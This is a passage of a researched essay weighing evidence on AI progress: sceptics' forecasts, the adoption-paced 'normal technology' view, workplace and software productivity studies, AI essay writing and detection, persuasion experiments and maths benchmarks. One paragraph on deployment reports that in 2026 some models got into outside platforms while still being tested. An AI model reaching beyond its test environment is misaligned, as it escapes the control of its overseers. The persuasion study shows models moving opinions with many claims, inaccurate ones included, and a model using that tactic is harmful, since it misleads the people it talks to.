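Karpathy's error came to light the fastest. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*) and thought it would take about a decade to make them work properly. By December he was delegating 80% of his programming to them. In March 2026 he told a podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since (Fortune, 2026). He explained that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). He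 joined Anthropic in May (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026), so he is no longer an outside critic, but he had changed his mind months before.

Other predictions still stand, including one that LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made in 2022, that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". But this prediction is very safe, because developers now add images, tools and reinforcement learning, and a system that did approximate human intelligence would probably not count as one trained on language alone.

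Karpathy also said in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away, according to Fortune (2025). No one can confirm this prediction until 2035, and his mistake about agents is a reason to trust it less.

Marcus's forecasts about business have done better. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI might "turn out to be a dud", and he then predicted that no company would keep a lasting technical lead, that prices would fall and that profits would be hard to make. In November 2026 he judged that prices were lower, competition was fiercer and profits were still hard to make. But *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, so "dud" describes the industry poorly. Low profits are also weak evidence about ability, since a very capable product can lose money if several firms sell one like it.

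Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965, Mitchell recalls, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026 Amodei said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do "end-to-end", a forecast that runs until January 2027.

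### Have the sceptics moved the standard?

Sceptics often respond to a surprising result by saying the developers trained the model for that particular test. This explanation is convincing when scores fall on new or altered questions, as GPT-4's did on later programming problems. It is much less convincing for problems that nobody had solved before, because no training text contained the answer. Developers may still have trained the model heavily in the same field, so success there doesn't show competence elsewhere.

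Marcus answers that tools outside the model deserve much of the credit. In Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says companies have surrounded their models with conventional programs since late 2023 but don't want to admit it. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming agent, Claude Code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of its more than 500,000 lines were infrastructure around the agent's basic loop of commands and results.

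Marcus is right that scaffolding matters, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But the number of lines of code doesn't show where the ability comes from. Infobae explains that the expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules, whereas today's scaffolding handles permissions, tools and memory while the model supplies the knowledge. Marcus can fairly say he recommended a combination. But his point does little to reassure anyone worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the model and its tools together.

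Opponents reply that whenever a model passes a test, sceptics decide that the test never measured intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes authors who say that AGI has arrived and that critics who demand a body show an "anthropocentric bias". These authors argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he could communicate only through text and synthesised speech. The Daily Nous critic finds the accusation unfair. Hawking had spent his childhood and youth in a healthy body, so his example shows that people can use intelligence without moving, but not that a system can acquire it without moving.

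Changing the standard is reasonable when a result shows that a test was a poor measure of the ability people cared about. Deep Blue showed this about chess, and nobody now thinks that Hofstadter's critics should have accepted it as generally intelligent. It is less reasonable to find a test's flaws only after a machine passes it, or to make claims that no result could contradict. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet quotes Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, as saying that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money towards language models. Nobody can test that claim, because those years can't be rerun. If a sceptic says today that a robot working in an unfamiliar house, or a model that learns a job over six months, would change their mind, they can't fairly dismiss that result later.

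Some people who doubt the models' competence still see dangers in AI. LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and blames recent security incidents on companies' inexperience in cybersecurity, but TVW quotes him as calling centralised control of AI "the biggest danger". *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) describes the leading laboratories' work as "irreversible and incredibly dangerous", although Marcus doesn't worry much about extinction. An agent that misunderstands unfamiliar situations can do serious damage if someone gives it access to a hospital's computers.

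## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the pace of change

A third group of researchers thinks that organisations' decisions about adopting AI determine how fast it changes society. A hospital, for example, normally decides for itself whether to let an AI agent use its computers. These researchers expect models to keep improving quickly, but think organisations will need years or decades to make full use of them. If they are right, society has more time to respond to a startling new model than it seems to have.

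### From a new method to a changed economy

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, rather than as something like a new species that will decide its own future. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades.

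Like the RAND study, *AI as Normal Technology* separates what AI can do from its effects on society, but it divides the path into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a coding assistant. Adoption is someone's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the longer process in which use spreads, and firms, laws and habits change to suit it. In slides of the same title, published by the World Bank, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods. "Uplift studies" can test whether professionals do better work with a product than without it. Surveys track adoption, and economic statistics eventually show diffusion. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about a method, and someone still has to find out whether the method makes a useful product.

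Making that product takes a long time when mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed only hours to become better at chess than any human, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

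Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, which a model can't learn from documents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, while privacy concerns limit how much data they can pool. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, which society has good reason to restrict.

Their main historical comparison is electricity. Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that around 1900 most factories had one huge steam engine, which drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little beyond no longer needing anyone to shovel coal. It worked better to give each machine its own small motor and arrange the factory around the order of the work, but this required new buildings,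 different training and more freedom for workers. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear gain in the productivity statistics.

The comparison with factory electrification explains how a good technology can be widely available for decades without much effect. It is a poor guide to how long AI will take, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, while a firm can use a language model on the computers it already has. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people need time to change how they work even when a product is free and instantly available. This is a good reason to expect some delay, but not necessarily 40 years.

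Economists had made a related argument in The Gradient in 2023. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* begins with essential services such as healthcare and education, which have proved hard to make more efficient. As televisions and food get cheaper, these services take up a larger share of people's income and slow growth. If AI automated most tasks but not all, the remaining ones could slow growth in the same way.

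### STABL and the restatement of November 2026

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that powerful technologies often have effects nobody predicted, in response to readers who took "normal" to mean that little would happen. Few people foresaw "AI psychosis", the delusions that chatbots seem to encourage in some users, and the election manipulation that many predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2021 forecasts by Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Such errors are a reason to distrust any forecast of how fast society will change, including Narayanan and Kapoor's own.

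The same guide summarizes their view as a chain of causes in which a more capable model affects society only once people deploy it, and people can intervene at many points along the way. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that doubled its own speed would still need a regulator's permission to sell a drug.

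On 10 November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They also want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks and recover, the most neglected.

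Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a doubter answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

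Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects that calling AI "normal" makes its spread look like inevitable progress and hides the corporate and military interests behind it. She says people can refuse a technology. Her point fits the claim that adoption is a decision, but it counts against Narayanan's advice that governments promote diffusion. If a school has good reasons to keep chatbots out, no one needs to change its decision.

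The restatement also changes what the view implies for policy. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor mostly warned against drastic measures. STABL's founders now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two positions are compatible, because the measures Narayanan and Kapoor opposed were meant to contain a superintelligence. But institutions reform slowly, so the founders are closer, at least on timing, to people who want to prepare now than the word "normal" suggests.

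### What firms report

If adoption sets the pace, surveys should show many firms trying AI, fewer relying on it, and small effects on output. Surveys broadly show this pattern, although their numbers differ. The US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. An estimate in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the share in late 2025 at 11%, weighted by employment, about a percentage point lower than shortly before. According to another tracker, 12.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2025, barely up from 12.1% a year earlier.

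Growth has since resumed. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a newer version of the Census question. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate.

Other surveys find far more users. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey in which AI use had risen from 56% to 86% in two years. All 2,473 respondents had attended the bank's programme for small businesses, so they may be keener on new tools than most owners. Even so, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 86% of the owners who used AI relied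 on chatbots and 18% used agents.

Academics show a similar gap. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Most academics can choose their own tools, so corporate bureaucracy probably explains little of the gap.

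Large companies are expanding their use of AI agents, but reports of an effect on earnings have not become more common. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

The US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) reports that 69% of their firms used AI and that the average gain in productivity over three years was about 0.3%. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that 89% saw no effect on productivity. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. These figures are the executives' own estimates, and the last interviews took place in January 2026, before the year's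 strongest models appeared.

The effect could be so small because people used generative AI for so little of their working time. Narayanan cites an estimate of between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. If it made those hours 25% more productive, overall productivity would rise by between 0.125% and 0.875%, a range that includes the executives' 0.3%.

However, small effects don't show that organisations are the cause, because firms would also gain little if the models still lacked abilities that the work needs, as Dwarkesh Patel argued. A fairer test of the adoption argument is an industry where the models are strong and the users are enthusiastic.

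### Software firms as a test

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, bundles of proposed changes that colleagues normally check before they become part of the program. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

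AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first took up the tools, and most of the gain came with accumulated use. Developers chose when to start, so other differences may have affected the result. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%. Both estimates were statistically uncertain, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

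Adoption also raised output more in newer code, by 44% in collections begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The older code also used older technology, so age itself may not be the cause. Still, the pattern resembles what happened in the factories that had to work around their old shafts and belts.

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects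 and issued only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The study does not cover software that companies write for internal use, where the benefits might be larger.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating software as a chain in which people must still review, combine and release what AI produces. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A value of zero would mean that AI output cannot replace human effort at all, and they estimate 0.25. For a single step in which both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula is

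output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing beyond that. To raise output much further, a firm has to speed up the human step or remove it.

The company that He and colleagues studied partly removed the limit set by human review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, but that measure misses many defects.

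These studies support the adoption argument against the reply that the models aren't good enough, because the delay appears even where the models write most of the code. Results vary between settings, and in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. But a determined company reorganised its work in ten months rather than decades, partly by checking less. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI, but at this company the volume of work grew beyond what the available people could control.

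### Jobs, and the hires that never happen

Changes in employment should come late in the process, so Narayanan and Kapoor would expect few so far. In the Goldman survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce, while 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added positions. By contrast, 47% of small firms in a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said AI was creating jobs, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Differences in the questions and samples probably explain more of this gap than the economy does.

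Overall figures can also hide losses among particular workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update Stanford's "Canaries" study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* and find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. But a study by Wu found no clear effect on young workers.

Remote work could also explain the gap. Many jobs that AI can help with are computer jobs that people can also do from home. If firms hire fewer beginners for remote teams because beginners are harder to train at a distance, the drop in hiring will look like an effect of AI. Researchers could check this by comparing AI-exposed jobs that people do at home with those they do in an office. A similar gap in both would count against remote work as the main cause.

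Surveys of employers could easily miss a loss of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), small firms responding to AI were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. An owner who doesn't fill a vacancy can truthfully report that the workforce hasn't changed, but someone looking for a first job has one fewer place to apply. The evidence is not yet good enough to estimate how many young people this has affected. A labour ministry would probably see the effect earlier in job advertisements for beginners than in redundancies.

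AI may also leave an occupation intact while doing much of its work. Narayanan uses the example of radiologists, for whom forecasters expect growing demand although nobody has identified a skill at which they beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, predictions of job losses based on the number of tasks a model can do would be too high.

### Users who don't have to wait

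oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points out that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without AI being like earlier technologies. Some users also skip most of the steps that slow down a hospital or a bank.

About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using AI. This is a good response about productivity, which depends on hours of use, but a weaker one about harms that require only a person with a phone. For example, someone can develop delusions after long conversations with a chatbot whether or not employers have reorganised work around AI.

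AI companies can use a new model in their own laboratories as soon as they have trained it, without customers or outside approval. The claim that risks arise at deployment fits the events of 2026 badly, because the models that got into outside platforms did so during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with internet access is a kind of deployment that the company controls. But then deployment can begin before the public or a regulator knows that the model exists. Early use by developers could therefore speed up AI research and create dangers inside a laboratory without necessarily making courts or hospitals change any sooner.

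The adoption argument is least reassuring about attackers, because the unreliability that delays honest users barely slows someone who can keep trying after failures. An agent that fails 95 times in 100 is useless to a hospital that wants help with prescriptions, but a criminal can try the same agent on 100 hospitals. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is more than 99%. Some attackers face other bottlenecks. A person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, though someone breaking into computers needs much less.

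Defenders can update their systems only as fast as their organisations allow, so slow adoption can widen the attackers' lead. This is one reason oliviahelens doesn't want defenders to slow down, and it strengthens STABL's case for resilience. Narayanan also warns that restricting access to models can make attacks more sudden when the restrictions fail. A temporary restriction could still help if defenders got the model first and used the time to repair their systems.

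### Four open questions

People who want to prepare now, people who doubt the models' competence and people who expect slow adoption accept many of the same facts. They disagree mainly about these questions:

- Is skill on a test real skill? Sceptics such as Melanie Mitchell suspect that models often succeed by shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most valuable professional work is also the hardest to test, while people who want to prepare now treat rapid gains across many tests as a sign of real ability.
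- Do separate skills add up to general competence? LeCun thinks that something essential is missing, namely a usable model of the physical world. Others expect developers to fill such gaps one by one, and STABL's founders think organisations would still need time to use a more general system.
- Does progress feed itself? If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, forecasts based on past progress will be too slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of the research to increase gradually, and think that outside limits would still slow the effects on society.
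- Will a clearer warning come in time? Waiting makes sense if trouble builds up slowly and in public view. It is a bad bet if the decisive change happens inside a laboratory, or if the first clear sign is a successful attack.

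## Essay writing: quality, detection and persuasion

Essays show why it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a test has real skill. Developers train language models to produce fluent text, so a fluent paragraph is weak evidence of what else a model can do. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which was the person. Three models, given suitable instructions, were judged to be the person at least half the time. The researchers conclude that models can imitate people in short conversations, but question how well the test measures intelligence.

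Fluent models cause a more immediate problem for schools and universities. Teachers have long treated a good essay as proof that a student did the work and understood the subject, but that made sense only while a good essay was hard to produce any other way.

### From a newspaper column to exam papers

In September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion column generated by GPT-3, with the message that readers had nothing to fear from AI. The editors had generated eight versions and combined the best parts, so the column reflected a good deal of human judgement.

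In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues set up 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading and submitted 63 exam papers written by GPT-4 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The papers were for take-home exams in five psychology modules. Some exams asked for four short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers put each question into a standard prompt and handed in the result almost unchanged. Nearly all the markers were aware of the threat from ChatGPT, but none knew about the experiment.

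The markers flagged 4 of the 63 papers, so 94% went undetected, and they mentioned AI in only two of those four. On average, GPT-4's grades were about five percentage points higher than the students', or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of the students' papers beat GPT-4's median grade in the same module.

The researchers left the four flagged papers out of the grade comparison, and some of the real students had probably used AI too. In the only final-year module, GPT-4's grades were towards the bottom of the students' range, though the researchers submitted just three GPT-4 papers there. The experiment covered a single department, whose marking system had no AI detector. The results show that GPT-4 could satisfy the markers, but because the exams were meant for human candidates, they don't show that it understood psychology.

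### Do readers prefer model prose?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models, including GPT-4o, with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both groups produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The judges were 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 general readers with a college education. None of the judges knew which excerpts came from a model.

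When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers somewhat preferred the models'. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. After that, the trained readers chose the model's excerpt as the better writing about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. The cost was typically $81 per author.

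A short excerpt doesn't show that a model can sustain a novel, and the general readers barely agreed with one another about quality. Still, the trained readers' change of mind is striking, because many of them were judging their own profession. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews in which many writers responded that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it.

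Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested six whole short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, on 1,682 people, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing, but also rated stories higher when they were labelled as human-written, whether or not the label was true. Because the study used only three human stories, the preference for ChatGPT's may reflect those stories more than human fiction in general. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, as PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers rated writing lower if they believed a machine had produced it.

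### Can anyone tell?

Most people are poor at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as chance. Lecturers do a little better. In a study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

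Using language models seems to help people detect AI text more than teaching experience does. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect AI text well, while people who rarely use language models do badly and are overconfident. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) gave one well-informed reader 120 introductions to research articles, half of them written by Claude, and the reader judged 108 correctly. The reader caught all 30 that Claude had written to a standard pattern of argument, but only 24 of the 30 it had written without one. One reader's results can't show how common this ability is.

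Detection software has improved greatly. Scarfe and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an early detector that caught only 26% of AI text. The commercial detector Pangram caught 97% of the excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues generated by prompting models without fine-tuning, and it wrongly flagged none of the human ones. But it caught only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models. A student who pastes a question into a chatbot therefore runs a real risk of being caught, though someone who fine-tunes a model may not.

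Even a low error rate matters when a university checks thousands of essays. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 essays come from a model, and a detector catches 97% of these but flags 1% of the human-written ones. It would flag 970 model essays and 90 human-written ones, so about one accusation in twelve would be false. The company behind GPTZero, another detector, has warned teachers against using its results to punish students.

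Sometimes nobody can determine whether a writer used AI. Readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using it, and a detector also indicated AI use. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether models can change people's minds, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and they compared the change in agreement with the effect of a chat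 about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, beat every group.

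| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be chance. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them. The number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to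 persuasion as accurate ones.

The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from speed and volume, so it is weak evidence of superior reasoning. The concern about propaganda remains, because a propagandist has no reason to slow the model down.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

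Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A political campaign would have to persuade voters to chat for 15 minutes, and perhaps to chat again before the election.

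### What students learn

Whether AI harms learning depends largely on what students ask it to do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and banned it for the rest. Everyone then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later for a surprise test and another essay, also without AI.

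The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those without, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who mainly asked the AI for explanations kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write for them did 1.5 standard deviations better on the first essay than the group without AI, but no better on the unaided essay a week later. However, these students made up only 9% of the AI users, fewer than ten people, and had chosen for themselves how to use the tool.

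Other experiments better isolate the effect of how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes review six in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor or doing more of the thinking themselves. This raised later test scores in four of them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) studied 55 programming students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on coding tasks, compared with 69% for those with an ordinary web search, but the ChatGPT group remembered less afterwards.

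The Middlebury College students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment also spent about the same time on the task with or without AI, but in ordinary coursework, students can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary schools in which AI lowered exam marks mainly among the pupils who finished their homework fastest.

### The essay as proof

A student who hands in a better essay may therefore have learned either more or less. Suppose 80% of students who understand a topic hand in a good essay, compared with 10% of those who don't. If half the class understands the topic, a teacher who reads a good essay can be 89% confident that its author does. Now suppose half of the students who don't understand the topic use a model, which gives them the same 80% chance of a good essay. The share of all students without understanding who hand in a good essay rises from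 10% to 45%, and the teacher's confidence falls to 64%.

These figures are invented, but the calculation only requires the model to satisfy the marker, as GPT-4 did at Reading, not to understand anything. Good essays by models are therefore strong evidence that unsupervised essays no longer prove much about students, but weak evidence that AI is close to general competence. Honest students are harmed too, because teachers have less reason to trust their work.

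An essay can also mislead readers about its author's ability when the author has no intention of cheating. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph of opinion and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. Such a paragraph may be sincere, but it shows little about how well its author can write.

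University admissions offices have had the same problem. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used software to score the writing in application essays, then abandoned the scores because so many applicants used AI, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). Tulane University dropped its essay on why applicants wanted to study there, partly because of AI, though it said the essay had mattered little in recent years. Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia dropped their own essays but still read the essay applicants send to many colleges. Georgia Tech's admissions director, Mary Tipton Woolley, said AI was only part of the reason, since years of published advice had already made many of the essays sound alike, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise*.

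### Can institutions adapt?

Universities are well placed to adapt because they set their own requirements and can change them each year. Scarfe and colleagues report that many had moved exams back into supervised rooms by 2024. This restores proof that students did their own work, but only for what they can show in a few hours, not for coursework that takes weeks of independent research. Universities also lose some benefits of exams at home, which are cheaper to run and easier for students with mental health conditions or other responsibilities.

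Dropping an admissions essay removes unreliable evidence but doesn't replace it with anything better. Some universities have kept theirs. The University of Michigan spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers, up from 25 to 30 in the past, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. The admissions director of its business school says the essays are meant to show what applicants have learned, not to test their language. But a model can also write a convincing account of what someone has learned.

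Other methods rely less on the finished text. Michigan's business school also asks for evidence of things applicants have done. The California Institute of Technology uses an AI system to question applicants about their research, and professors view the exchange later. The James G. Martin Center's *The AI Problem in College Admissions* (2026) recommends interviews, timed writing and a return to test scores. For coursework, Contractor and Reyes's experiment suggests that a teacher could let students use AI for the first essay and then have them write about the same topic unaided a week later.

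The claim that institutions adapt is therefore partly right, but they have done so slowly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years later colleges were still rewriting their rules on AI in applications. Caltech's dean of admissions, Ashley Pallie, told CNN that "students are moving faster than admissions offices". In the meantime, universities have awarded places and degrees partly on essays whose authorship they couldn't check. Checking is even harder for an official who receives 10,000 letters about a proposed law, because the official can't interview every sender the way a university can question a student about an essay.

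## Mathematics: from school problems to research results

Mathematics is one of the best fields for measuring what language models can do. A correct proof establishes its theorem whoever or whatever wrote it, unlike a good essay, which no longer proves much about the person who hands it in. A sceptic can also check each step of a proof. Developers use this kind of checking to train models, which helps explain why the models have improved so quickly.

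### Five years of tests

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Their best system, built on GPT-3, solved about 55%. The same year, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues) introduced 12,500 harder problems from school competitions. The models tested scored between 3% and 7%. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

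In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on these problems. The consensus was that models would solve about 13% of them by mid-2022 and 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 55% (GPT-3 system, 2021) | 92% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| MATH, competition problems | 3–7% (2021) | 95% on a sample of 500 (o1, 2024) |
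| AIME, a harder American competition | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 74% (o1, 2024) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points (July 2024) | 35 of 42 points (July 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, near-research problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |

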